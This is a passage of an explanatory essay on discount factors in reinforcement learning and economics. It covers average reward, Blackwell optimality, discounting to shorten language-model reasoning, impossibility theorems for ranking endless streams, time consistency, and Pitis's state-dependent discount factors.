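The simplest alternative is the undiscounted total, which is finite if the agent reaches the end of the task. Pushing against the wall then has an infinite total penalty, so the robot walks to the goal.

For a task with no end, designers can use the average reward, which is the total over the first T steps divided by T, in the limit as T grows. The three loops of Kaelbling, Littman and Moore have averages of 2, 10 and 11, so an agent that maximises the average chooses the third. But rewards on a finite number of steps don't affect the average. A policy that earns 1,000 on the first step and 1 on every later step has the same average as one that earns nothing on the first step and 1 thereafter. If a task ends and the reward is zero from then on, every policy has an average of zero.

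A designer can avoid this problem by restarting the task each time it ends, but Georgiev and colleagues show that this can change which plan is best. Suppose one route to a goal costs 10 and takes 5 steps, and another costs 12 and takes 10 steps. A robot that makes the trip once should take the first route. A robot that repeats the trip forever and minimises its average cost per step will take the second, which costs 1.2 per step instead of 2. Adding a bonus for each arrival can correct this, but only if it is the right size.

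There is also a way of judging policies for endless tasks in which the value of γ makes no difference. Suppose a designer scores a policy by the average of its discounted values, weighting each state by the fraction of time that the policy spends there in the long run. Call this score J. The value of each state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the next state follows the same long-run distribution. So J equals the average reward plus γJ, which means that

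J = average reward / (1−γ).

Every γ below 1 then ranks policies in the same order as the average reward. γ can affect the ranking only if the designer weights the states in some other way, for example by counting only the agent's starting state.

The statistician David Blackwell introduced another criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ from some threshold up to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher note that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. For the three loops the threshold is 10/11, and for the robot starting at the wall it is about 0.916. Unlike the average, Blackwell optimality reflects the 1,000 on the first step.

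A Blackwell optimal agent uses time only to break ties. If two policies both collect a total of 2 and then nothing, but one collects it sooner, only the quicker policy is Blackwell optimal, because every γ below 1 favours it. But the agent would wait any finite number of steps for a slightly larger reward.

In practice, the threshold is hard to determine. Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of about 0.83 in one small navigation task and different thresholds in other tasks. Setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe slows learning and causes numerical problems.

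### Shortening a language model's reasoning

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to make language models reason more briefly. Before it answers a maths problem, such a model writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, multiplied by γ once for every token of reasoning. For γ close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

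p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

where p is the chance of a correct answer and L is the average length of a successful attempt. Differences in p matter most, and L decides between policies that are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that any Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

If γ is too low, the model gives up accuracy to save tokens. Suppose it can be right 90 per cent of the time with 400 tokens or 85 per cent of the time with 100. With γ = 0.9999 the two options are worth 0.86 and 0.84, so the longer reasoning is better. With γ = 0.999 they are worth 0.60 and 0.77.

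Ayoub and colleagues trained four models and made twelve comparisons on six sets of maths problems. Discounting shortened the average response by 13 to 43 per cent. Accuracy fell in three comparisons, by at most 1.2 percentage points, and rose in the other nine, by up to 10 points. The largest rises were on two short competition papers, where 10 points is only a few questions. Ayoub and colleagues had chosen each γ so that accuracy in training was at least as high as without discounting. They also tried a range of values on another model, where lower values of γ shortened the responses further but could also reduce accuracy.

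Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on one test by between half a point and a point. The model sometimes left out the formatting that the grading program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

These models' responses have a maximum length, so the total reward is finite even without discounting. Developers use γ here because they want to save time and computing power, and a small penalty for each token would serve the same purpose.

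### Whether endless futures force discounting

Average reward and Blackwell optimality are ways to choose between endless streams without fixing a γ. Some economists have nevertheless argued that anyone who ranks endless streams must discount. The best-known argument comes from Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 article *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. Rawat lists impatience among Koopmans's assumptions, but in the article it is a conclusion. The assumptions are roughly these:

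- Every stream has a finite value, and streams that differ only slightly in every period have similar values.
- What happens in the first period can make a difference to the value.
- The ranking of what comes later doesn't depend on what happens in the first period, or the other way round.
- If two streams have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their ranking (Koopmans's stationarity condition).
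- There is a best stream and a worst one.

With a somewhat stronger version of the third assumption, the value V of a stream is the utility of its first period plus γ times the value of the rest. In an endless stream of 1s, the rest is the same stream, so V = 1 + γV. If γ were 1, then V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies. If γ were greater than 1, V would be negative, and an endless stream of 1s would be worse than an endless stream of 0s. So γ must be less than 1. This argument relies on the requirement that every endless stream have a finite value, and gives no reason to think that later utility matters less.

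In 1965 Peter Diamond published a result that addresses equal treatment of periods directly. He wanted a ranking that meets four conditions:

- It compares every pair of streams, without going round in circles.
- Raising the utility of one period and lowering none makes a stream better.
- Swapping the utilities of two periods makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- It is continuous. If a series of streams are all exactly as good as x, and they get closer and closer to y in every period at once, then y is also exactly as good as x.

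No ranking meets all four. To see why, suppose a stream starts with 0 and later contains, for every whole number n, a block of n periods with utilities 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The block for n = 4 is ¼, ½, ¾, 1. A few swaps can move the 1 to the first period, shift the other three utilities one period later, and put the 0 where the ¼ was. The first period gains 1, and the four periods in the block lose ¼ each. Because only a few swaps were made, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.

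With the block for n = 1,000, the first period gains 1 and a thousand periods lose 0.001 each. As n grows, the new streams approach one in which the first period has risen to 1 and the others are unchanged. By continuity, that stream is exactly as good as the original. But it must also be better, because one period has improved and none has got worse.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that, even without continuity, it is impossible to give every stream a number so that better streams have higher numbers and the conditions about improvements and swaps hold. This is true even if the utility of each period can only be 0 or 1. Their proof constructs a pair of streams for every real number between 0 and 1. One stream in each pair is better than the other, so there would be a gap between their two numbers, and the gaps for different pairs would never overlap. Each gap would therefore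 contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

Someone who wants to treat all periods alike can give up a different condition instead. Diamond's continuity condition is hard to accept for anyone who cares about totals. It measures the difference between two streams by the largest change in a single period, so it treats a thousand losses of 0.001 as very small, even though they add up to 1. Requiring a number for every stream makes calculation easier, but that is no reason to care less about someone's pleasure because it comes later.

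The reply has a drawback, however. A common alternative is the overtaking rule, which counts one stream as better if its running total is ahead from some point on. It can't rank 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … against 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, because the lead changes at every step. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings respect improvements and swaps, but later work showed that nobody can write one down explicitly.

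| Rule | Treats all periods alike | Counts a gain in one period | Ranks every pair | Is continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average | Yes | No | Only if the averages settle | Yes |
| Overtaking | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The impossibility results are about ranking every conceivable stream. An agent with finitely many states and actions has a much easier problem, which always has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Ramsey avoided discounting by assuming that utility has a maximum, which he called bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it. That total can be finite even if the future is endless. So an agent with an endless future has to discount only if it also insists on conditions that it may not need.

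### Infinite totals under the stopping reading

The stopping reading does not always solve the problem of infinite totals without impatience. An agent that is sure to stop eventually receives only finitely many rewards, but its expected total can still be infinite. With a reward of 1 per period and a chance h of stopping each period, the expected total is 1/h. An agent that is unsure of h has to average 1/h over the values it considers possible, and that average can be infinite.

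Suppose an agent is almost certain that its chance of stopping in each period is 10 per cent, but assigns a probability of one in a million to that chance being zero. Its probability of surviving any number of periods is then at least one in a million. If it receives a reward of 1 in every period, its expected total reward over an endless future is infinite, because each period adds at least one millionth. The same is true for any constant positive reward and any positive probability that the chance of stopping is zero.

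Ruling out a hazard of zero doesn't always make the expected total finite. If h is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent, the average of 1/h is still infinite because values close to zero contribute so much, as with some Gamma distributions. Even when the total is finite, very unlikely cases can account for most of it. If the one-in-a-million possibility is a hazard of one in a billion instead of zero, the agent's expected total is about 1,010, of which that possibility contributes 1,000.

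An agent whose expected total reward is infinite can still make some choices. It should prefer a reward of 2 per period to 1 per period, because 2 is better however many periods there are. But it would give up any finite reward for the slightest increase in its chance of never stopping, which seems absurd.

The agent could avoid this by adding a preference for sooner to its belief about stopping. If its only reason for doing so is to make the total finite, the preference is a computing device. It could also cap the utility of a whole life, but then that utility would no longer be the sum of its rewards, and its choices would no longer match those of an agent that discounts. A constant γ below 1 avoids the problem only because it rules out the possibility that the agent will never stop.

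### The agent's goal or its designer's approximation

A designer who uses γ as a computing device has two discount factors in mind, one for the task and a lower one for the program. Amit and colleagues use a separate symbol for each. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that researchers usually train a program with discounting but measure its performance by its undiscounted total reward over runs of a fixed length. An agent that knew its designers had done this would have good reason to regard its γ as their approximation.

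The designers of the robot that pushes against the wall forever built it to reach position 5, and they would regard its behaviour as a fault. One might object that the robot is doing exactly what it should, because an agent's goal is whatever its designers built it to maximise, here the discounted sum. That objection is convincing only if the agent takes its goal from the formula and ignores why the designers chose it.

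Even if γ is an approximation, the agent shouldn't simply replace it with 1. When its model of the world is poor, a lower γ can give better results by the designers' undiscounted standard, as on the path of 50 steps. The agent should raise γ as its model improves or it gets more time to compute. It can also check whether its plan changes when it moves γ closer to 1. If not, the approximation is probably harmless. If the plan changes from waiting at the wall to walking to the goal, the agent was planning to wait because of discounting, and it should find out whether its designers wanted that.

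An agent can't tell from the value of its discount factor γ alone whether its developers prefer sooner rewards or only used γ as a computational approximation. The developers in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments wanted shorter reasoning, so a model that treated its γ as only an approximation and ignored it would be ignoring part of what they had asked for.

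## Whether consistency over time requires a constant discount factor

Convenience is one reason to use a constant γ. Another, which economists usually give, is that an agent with any other discount function will make plans and then abandon them. If the economists are right, an agent has a reason to keep its discount factor constant whatever that factor represents.

### Plans that survive a second look

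Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines someone who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over time and later reconsiders the plan. Their tastes and supplies have turned out as they expected, so only the date has changed. Strotz asks under what conditions this person will still want to follow the plan.

Suppose the weight of a reward depends only on its delay. At date 0, dates 1 and 2 have weights D(1) and D(2). At date 1, they are zero and one period away, so their weights are 1 and D(1). A person will keep the division of goods planned at date 0 only if the ratio of the weights stays the same, which requires D(2)/D(1) = D(1), or D(2) = D(1)². Comparing dates 2 and 3 in the same way gives D(3) = D(1)³, and so on. The discount function must therefore be exponential, with γ = D(1).

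Callender illustrates the argument with a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week. Ann discounts by half for every week of delay. Ben discounts by half for the first week and not at all after that, because he dislikes waiting but doesn't mind whether he waits one week or two. If both value money in proportion to its amount, the payments are worth:

| Payment | Ann (weights 1, 0.5, 0.25) | Ben (weights 1, 0.5, 0.5) |
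|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 100 | 100 |
| $110 in a week | 55 | 55 |
| $100 in a week | 50 | 50 |
| $110 in two weeks | 27.50 | 55 |

Ann and Ben would both take $100 now over $110 in a week. If both payments are delayed by a week, Ann still prefers the $100, but Ben prefers the $110. If Ben applies the same weights next week, counting delays from that day, he will switch to the $100, because the $110 will still be a week away and he gives money a week away half weight, which makes it worth 55 to him.

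A trader who knew this could make money from him. Suppose Ben is due to receive $100 in a week. He would pay up to $5 now to receive $110 in two weeks instead, so the trader charges him $2 for the exchange, which Ann would refuse. A week later, Ben would pay up to $45 to switch back and have the $100 at once, and the trader charges him $20. Ben ends up with the $100 he was originally due, but has paid the trader $22.

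Strotz judged people like Ben less harshly than many later economists did. He saw "nothing patently irrational" in disagreeing with one's later self, as long as one takes the conflict into account. One way is to restrict one's later choices, as Strotz did when he chose to receive his salary in twelve payments a year instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. Another is to pick the best plan that one will actually follow.

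*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of an agent whose preferences change over time. The agent can take a reward of 4 on the first step and nothing afterwards, or it can take 1 on the first step and then choose between 3 on the second step and 1 on the second step followed by 3 on the third. At the start, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the three options are worth 8, 5 and 9, and it prefers the last. But on the second step, its weights for the second and third steps will be 3 and 1. It will then prefer the immediate 3, worth 9, to the 1 followed by 3, worth 6. An agent that foresees this change takes the 4 at the start, because 8 is more than the 5 it would otherwise get.

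### Axioms for a constant rate

Strotz assumed that people add up weighted utilities. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started instead from conditions on how an agent ranks endless streams, including his stationarity condition that removing a shared first period doesn't change the ranking. In 1982, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein gave axioms for a simpler problem, the choice between single rewards on different dates. According to Callender, four of their five axioms are common assumptions that give the agent a well-defined utility function. The fifth is stationarity, which here means that delaying both rewards by the same amount doesn't change which one the agent prefers. An agent that satisfies all five prefers x at date t to y at date t′ exactly when

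γᵗu(x) > γᵗ′u(y).

The theorem doesn't determine γ, because for any γ between 0 and 1, some utility function fits the agent's choices. For example, Ann has a γ of 0.5 and values money in proportion to its amount, but someone with a γ of 0.25 whose utility is the square of the amount would make the same choices between single payments. This person values $100 now at 10,000 and $110 in a week at 0.25 × 12,100 = 3,025, which are the squares of Ann's values, 100 and 55. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to offer them streams of several payments, or gambles.

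Callender reports that a textbook calls these conditions the "axioms of rationality for time discounting", but doubts that stationarity has much appeal by itself. Suppose someone prefers fish, vegetables and fish on three successive days to vegetables, fish and vegetables. Under Koopmans's version of stationarity, they must still prefer the first menu when a day of fish is added before both. But the first menu would then begin with two days of fish in a row, which they may dislike even if the second fish tastes as good as the first.

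The person in this example cares about the pattern of meals, so the example is an objection to adding up separate rewards at least as much as to a constant discount rate. Someone who doesn't care about patterns can still ask why a week's delay should matter as much next year as it does now. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, whereas consistency has some.

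### Stationarity, invariance and consistency

Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes three conditions that economists had often treated as the same. In the definitions below, (x, t) is a reward x on date t.

- **Stationarity:** if an agent judging from date s is indifferent between (x, t+a) and (y, t+b), then it is also indifferent between (x, t′+a) and (y, t′+b), still judging from s.
- **Invariance:** if an agent judging from date s is indifferent between (x, s+a) and (y, s+b), then at date s′ it is indifferent between (x, s′+a) and (y, s′+b).
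- **Consistency:** if an agent judging from date s is indifferent between (x, t+a) and (y, t+b), then it is also indifferent between them when it judges from date s′.

Each condition must hold for all rewards, dates and delays. The differences are easier to see with three questions:

- **A:** Today, would you choose $100 today or $110 in a week?
- **B:** Today, would you choose $100 in four weeks or $110 in five?
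- **C:** Four weeks from now, would you choose $100 at once or $110 a week later?

Stationarity requires the same answer to A and B, invariance the same answer to A and C, and consistency the same answer to B and C. If any two of these conditions hold, all three answers are the same, so the third condition holds too. Halevy proves the general result in the same way.

Most experiments ask only A and B, both on the same day. Someone who takes the $100 in A and the $110 in B violates stationarity but hasn't changed their mind. If they still want to wait when C comes up, they are consistent, and a trader can't sell them the same exchange twice. They do violate invariance, because their answers to A and C differ. An economist has to assume invariance to predict from A and B alone that they will abandon their plan.

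### What people do when asked again

Halevy tested the assumption by asking students all three questions. In the main experiment, 117 first-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. The amount at which a student switched to waiting measured their impatience. They made these choices for $100 immediately and for $100 in four weeks, then chose again four weeks later. Halevy ran the experiment in weekly tutorials so that collecting a later payment took no extra effort. He paid a few randomly chosen students for their $100 choices and the rest for similar choices a tenth the size.

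The students knew that they would choose again and that a coin toss would decide which of their two choices about weeks four and five counted. Some might therefore have repeated their earlier answer to reduce their risk. In a second experiment, with 59 students and a gap of five weeks, Halevy didn't tell them in advance what the later session would involve, and only the later choice counted for that session's payment. The results were similar:

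| Conditions the student's choices met | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35% | 37% |
| Stationarity only | 21% | 20% |
| Invariance only | 10% | 10% |
| Consistency only | 13% | 5% |
| None | 21% | 27% |

In the main experiment, 48 per cent of the students were consistent, and in the second, 42 per cent were. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 had made stationary choices, so the usual one-day experiment would not have detected their inconsistency. The usual explanation for a reversal is that someone is more impatient about immediate payments than distant ones, and stays that way as time passes. Only 3 of the 117 students in the main experiment and 5 of the 59 in the second fitted this explanation exactly.

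Students who made stationary choices were still more likely to be consistent. In the main experiment, 62 per cent of them were consistent, compared with 29 per cent of the others. In the second experiment, the figures were 65 and 12 per cent. Violating stationarity is therefore evidence, but not proof, that someone will later change their mind.

Some of the changes may also be noise, because each student filled in each list only once. Ignoring differences of a dollar raises the consistent share in the main experiment to 60 per cent. Other students may have run out of cash. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 every time on at least one list, and only four of them satisfied invariance. Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart in which 43.4 per cent of people were inconsistent, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. Inconsistency without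 a violation of stationarity was more common among people short of cash, who had suffered unexpected falls in income. Someone who changes a plan after losing income has learned something new, so the change doesn't show that their original way of discounting was at fault.

### Weights attached to dates

Ben changes his mind because he restarts his weights from the current week each time. Suppose he instead attaches the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to three particular weeks and keeps them. When the second week arrives, he compares 0.5 × 100 with 0.5 × 110 and still prefers to wait, so he is consistent even though his weights aren't exponential.

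Strotz had noticed the difference between weights that depend on delay and weights that depend on the calendar date. He might value champagne on his birthday, 26 September, more as the day approaches, which makes the weight depend on delay, but if he values it because of the date, the weight needn't change as the date gets closer. His proof that discounting must be exponential applies only to weights that depend on delay.

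Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which discount weights are consistent. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent gives at date k to a reward at date t. They prove that the agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each date k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

To stay consistent as time passes, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights together but may not change their ratios. Suppose two future dates have weights of 0.5 and 0.4 at first. A reward of 10 on the earlier date is worth 5 and a reward of 14 on the later date is worth 5.6, so the agent prefers the later one. If the weights become 1 and 0.8, both values double and the ranking stays the same. If they become 0.5 and 0.3, the later reward is worth only 4.2 and the agent changes its mind. Any change in the ratio reverses the agent's preference for some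 pair of rewards.

The theorem does not restrict the shape of the original weights. An agent can satisfy the condition by giving full weight to every step up to a known final date and none afterwards. An agent that is unsure of its chance of stopping and updates on its survival also satisfies it, with αₖ equal to 1 divided by its original chance of lasting until k.

An agent that gives its t-th step a weight of 1/t² is also consistent. At step 1, the next step counts for a quarter as much as the present one. This rises to 83 per cent at step 10 and 98 per cent at step 100. The agent's effective horizon is about 10 steps at step 10 and 100 at step 100. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a consistent function with a growing horizon for learning agents. Weights attached to time steps also work with the usual methods of reinforcement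 learning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the equations for the value of a policy under such weights, and extends its results to weights that shrink faster than exponential ones.

Strotz found that if the weights depend only on delay (invariance), only exponential weights keep choices consistent over time. The argument for a constant γ therefore requires invariance as well as consistency.

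### How bad inconsistency is

In his 2021 paper, Callender sets out what he considers the best argument for exponential discounting and then rejects it. The argument is that preferences should be consistent, since inconsistent people are open to exploitation, and invariant, since it seems arbitrary to treat one date differently from another merely because of its position in time. Consistency and invariance together imply stationarity, and so a constant discount rate.

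Callender doubts that being open to exploitation makes someone irrational. Philosophers have had a similar dispute about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. A trader has to know that Ben will change his mind, and at what prices, to exploit him. If Ben has good reason to think he will never meet such a trader, the mere possibility of one may not show that he should discount differently.

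The possible loss can also be tiny. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* gives the example of someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step except one, where they discount by 4.99 per cent. Offered $100 now or more one step later, this person normally waits for anything above about $105.26, but at the exceptional step they wait for anything above about $105.25. Only a payment between those two amounts could make them change their mind. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that the loss from inconsistency can't exceed roughly the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at different times. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function are therefore harmless.

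But an inconsistent agent can do badly without anyone exploiting it. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. The agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. On every step it plans to collect the larger reward on the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it waits two steps and collects 3/4.

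This weakens Callender's reply about missing traders, because the waiting agent fails by its own standards at every step. How much inconsistency matters depends on the agent's environment. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess often look a fixed number of moves ahead but seldom run into serious trouble from inconsistency, presumably because few games have rewards that keep growing.

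Callender's other objection is that people change. Someone who buys a bright orange car only because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange, not rational. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people should always keep to their old plans, but it doesn't refute Strotz, who assumed that a person's tastes develop as they expected. A person can predict that they will stop liking orange, plan to buy a blue car, and discount at a constant rate throughout.

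### Deriving a constant rate from temporal neutrality

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, offers a new defence of stationarity, based on the idea that the timing of a benefit doesn't matter in itself. He distinguishes two versions of temporal neutrality:

- **Tensed neutrality:** it makes no difference whether an event is past, present or future.
- **Tenseless neutrality:** it makes no difference where an event falls on the calendar, or whether it comes earlier or later than other events.

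"The concert is tomorrow" describes its tensed position, which changes every day. "The concert is on 5 March" describes its tenseless position, which doesn't.

Consistency holds if a person judges the same dated rewards the same way at different moments. Invariance holds if moving the person and the rewards along the calendar together, which changes the dates but not the delays, leaves the person's judgements unchanged. Halevy showed that these two conditions imply stationarity, and stationarity implies a constant discount rate when the rest of Fishburn and Rubinstein's axioms also hold.

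The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The objection about changing selves applies again to tensed neutrality. Another challenge is Derek Parfit's finding that many people care less about a pain once it is over. But that concerns discounting the past, and Callender finds few challenges to tensed neutrality about the future.

Tenseless neutrality is harder to defend without qualification, because birthdays, wars and financial crises happen on particular dates, and age matters too. Callender once drove an unreliable car and never filled the tank because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use the fuel. Defenders of neutrality reply that these are reasons connected with dates, not preferences about dates themselves. Callender doubts that anyone can separate the two in practice.

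He is more sympathetic to a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, who puts everything that depends on the calendar date into the utility of the outcome. Champagne on Strotz's birthday is then a different good from champagne the day after. The remaining discounting depends only on delay, so it must be exponential if the person is consistent. Strotz set up his model this way, with the date in the utility function and the delay in the discount function.

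Steele's reply keeps the theorem, but makes it much less informative about γ if utilities can depend on dates without limit. Suppose a consistent agent gives date t a weight of w(t). One can describe the agent as not discounting, with a utility of w(t)u(x) for a reward x at date t, or as having a γ of 0.9 and a utility of w(t)u(x)/0.9ᵗ. Both descriptions predict the same choices. Lattimore and Hutter mention a similar proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop explicit discounting and let the environment's rewards represent any preference for sooner. To give γ a definite meaning, one has to say which effects of time belong in utility and which belong in the discount function.

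Callender (2021) goes further, arguing that non-exponential discounting is often rational, for example when people face serious hazards, scarce meals or unsafe housing. But reading the discount factor as a chance of stopping already allows for such responses to risk, and they don't show that a preference for sooner should also be non-exponential. Callender also accepts that a constant rate may be right over short, stable periods, such as the night between setting an alarm and getting up for work. Little about the person or their circumstances is likely to change by morning, so neither of his main objections applies.

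### What consistency says about the size of γ

An agent with γ = 1 gives every date the same weight, so it never changes its mind because of the date. It satisfies stationarity, invariance and consistency. So does an agent with γ = 0.5 per day, which would take a reward of 1 today over a reward of a billion in 30 days, because the later reward is worth only 0.93 to it. Even an agent with a γ above 1, which gives more weight to later rewards, can satisfy all three conditions over a finite period. Consistency can therefore constrain the shape of an agent's discounting, but it isn't a reason to discount.

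An exponential discounter can also act in ways that most people would call short-sighted. Callender imagines one who spends a fortune in a wild weekend and wakes up on Monday with unpaid bills. If the person planned on Friday to do exactly this, they have been consistent, however much they regret it.

The conditions are also weaker than many defenders of temporal neutrality want. Callender quotes Henry Sidgwick's view that feelings next year should matter as much as feelings next minute, if one could be equally sure of both. Ann satisfies both consistency and invariance, yet gives next week's feelings half the weight of today's. The two conditions follow from neutrality but don't imply it, because they still allow the time between two rewards to affect their relative weight.

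Callender considers a stricter condition that would rule this out. In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the condition requires someone who prefers a red car to a blue one to prefer it even if the blue car arrives today and the red car in a hundred years. This forces γ to be 1. However, the formula given for the condition is too weak, because it compares two goods that arrive on the same date, and an exponential discounter with stable tastes satisfies it whatever their γ. The formula should require that the preference stay the same when either good is moved to another date.

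*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* also points out that economists usually criticise combinations of preferences, not single ones. That approach can't show that Ann's preference for sooner is a mistake, because the preference is consistent with everything else she wants. To argue that she should give next week the same weight as today, one has to judge the preference itself.

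Consistency bears most directly on the preference reading, where an agent that wants rewards sooner and discounts them only by how far away they are needs a constant γ to keep to its plans. On the stopping reading, an agent that updates on its survival will keep to its plans, so it has no reason to replace a changing hazard with a constant one. On the computational reading, an agent that adjusts γ and then changes its plans because it has learned something isn't inconsistent.

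## What axioms for choice under risk say about the discount factor

A consistent agent whose weights depend only on delay must discount exponentially, but the argument for this assumes that rewards arrive on known dates. An agent in a Markov decision process chooses between risky actions, and the weight it gives to the future could depend on what it does as well as on how long it waits. Pitis (2019) shows that even if such an agent follows the axioms of expected utility theory and keeps to its plans, its discount factor γ need not be constant. It can differ between actions and even be greater than 1.

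### Seven axioms and a change of units

The axioms apply to prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy, so it covers everything that might happen from there on, with its probabilities. Pitis assumes that the agent's preferences between prospects don't depend on the date or on what happened earlier. In plain words, the axioms are:

1. **Asymmetry:** an agent that prefers p to q doesn't also prefer q to p.
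2. **Negative transitivity:** if the agent doesn't prefer p to q, and doesn't prefer q to r, it doesn't prefer p to r.
3. **Independence:** if the agent prefers p to q, it still does when both come with the same added chance of getting r instead.
4. **Continuity:** if q lies between p and r, some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
5. **Irrelevance of unrealisable actions:** two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that can't arise.
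6. **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks later policies the same way just before an action as just after it.
7. **Horizon continuity:** following a policy for n steps and then switching to another is worth almost the same as following it forever, once n is large enough.

The first four are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. To see what dynamic consistency adds, fix a state s and an action a. Just before the action, the agent ranks later policies Π by U(s, a then Π). Just after it, the agent ranks them by the expected value of U(s′, Π), where s′ is the next state. By the sixth axiom the two rankings agree, including their rankings of gambles between policies. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the two utility functions can then differ only in their zero point and unit, so one is a multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiplier is Γ(s,a) and the constant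 is R(s,a):

U(s, a then Π) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

This is the usual equation for discounted value, except that the discount factor depends on the state and the action. The factor must be positive, but the proof does not require it to be the same for every action.

### The cliff

Pitis imagines a walker who goes along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Some plans that end on the low path are worth:

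| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle, wait one step and then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump twice in a row | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step and then jump twice | 60 |

Suppose γ is 0.9. A step on the middle path followed by a plan worth 80 is worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. A step on the high path followed by a plan worth 70 is worth 60, so its reward must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. The model therefore assigns a utility of −2/0.1 = −20 to staying on the middle path forever and −3/0.1 = −30 to staying on the high path. The correct utilities are 0 and 50, so the model ranks the two paths in the wrong order.

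Changing γ doesn't change which path ranks higher. The middle path has value (70 − 80γ)/(1−γ) and the high path has value (60 − 70γ)/(1−γ), so the middle path is always ahead by 10.

Yet the walker's preferences satisfy all seven axioms. They fit a model in which a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875. Staying on the high path is then worth 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50.

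These factors could reflect the walker's belief that each step carries a 50 per cent chance of a fatal fall on the high path and a 12.5 per cent chance on the middle path. The cliff example is therefore evidence against a constant γ, but not against interpreting a varying factor as the chance of continuing.

### Factors above 1

A variation on the example is harder to reconcile with the stopping reading. A walker who tries to stay on the high path now trips half the time and slides down to the middle one. Pitis gives a step on the high path a factor of 1.2. If the walker stays up for as long as possible, and jumps to the low path after a slip, the utility of this plan satisfies

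U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. The weight after n steps on the high path is 1.2ⁿ, but the chance of still being there is 0.5ⁿ. Their product is 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks, so the expected total is finite and all seven axioms hold.

A discount factor of 1.2 can't be only a belief about the chance of continuing, because a probability is at most 1. Such a belief might still be part of the factor. If the factor is a product βs of a preference β and a chance of continuing s, then β must be at least 1.2.

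In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) calls actions with a discount factor above 1 "amplifying" and gives investments as an example. Horizon continuity limits how often they can occur. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a factor of 0.5, and a risky one has a reward of −25 and a factor of 2. Always taking the safe action is worth 20. Always taking the risky one would give −25 − 50 − 100 and so on forever, so an agent with these two options violates the seventh axiom.

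Economists allow similar exceptions. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Stachurski and Zhang let the discount factor vary with the state and require it to be below 1 only on average in the long run. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also allows some factors to exceed 1, as long as the accumulated weights have a finite sum.

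A factor above 1 needn't mean that the agent prefers to have rewards later. Suppose an agent is patient and certain to continue, but dislikes risk in its total reward X, and its utility is 1 − e^(−0.1X). If it receives r first and a total of X afterwards, its utility is

(1 − e^(−0.1r)) + e^(−0.1r) × (1 − e^(−0.1X)).

The factor on the future is therefore e^(−0.1r), which is 0.82 after a gain of 2 and 1.22 after a loss of 2. Later rewards count for more after a loss because an agent with a lower total gets more utility from each additional reward. Here the factor reflects risk aversion rather than a preference for sooner rewards, a chance of stopping, or a computing device.

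### An argument for a limit of 1

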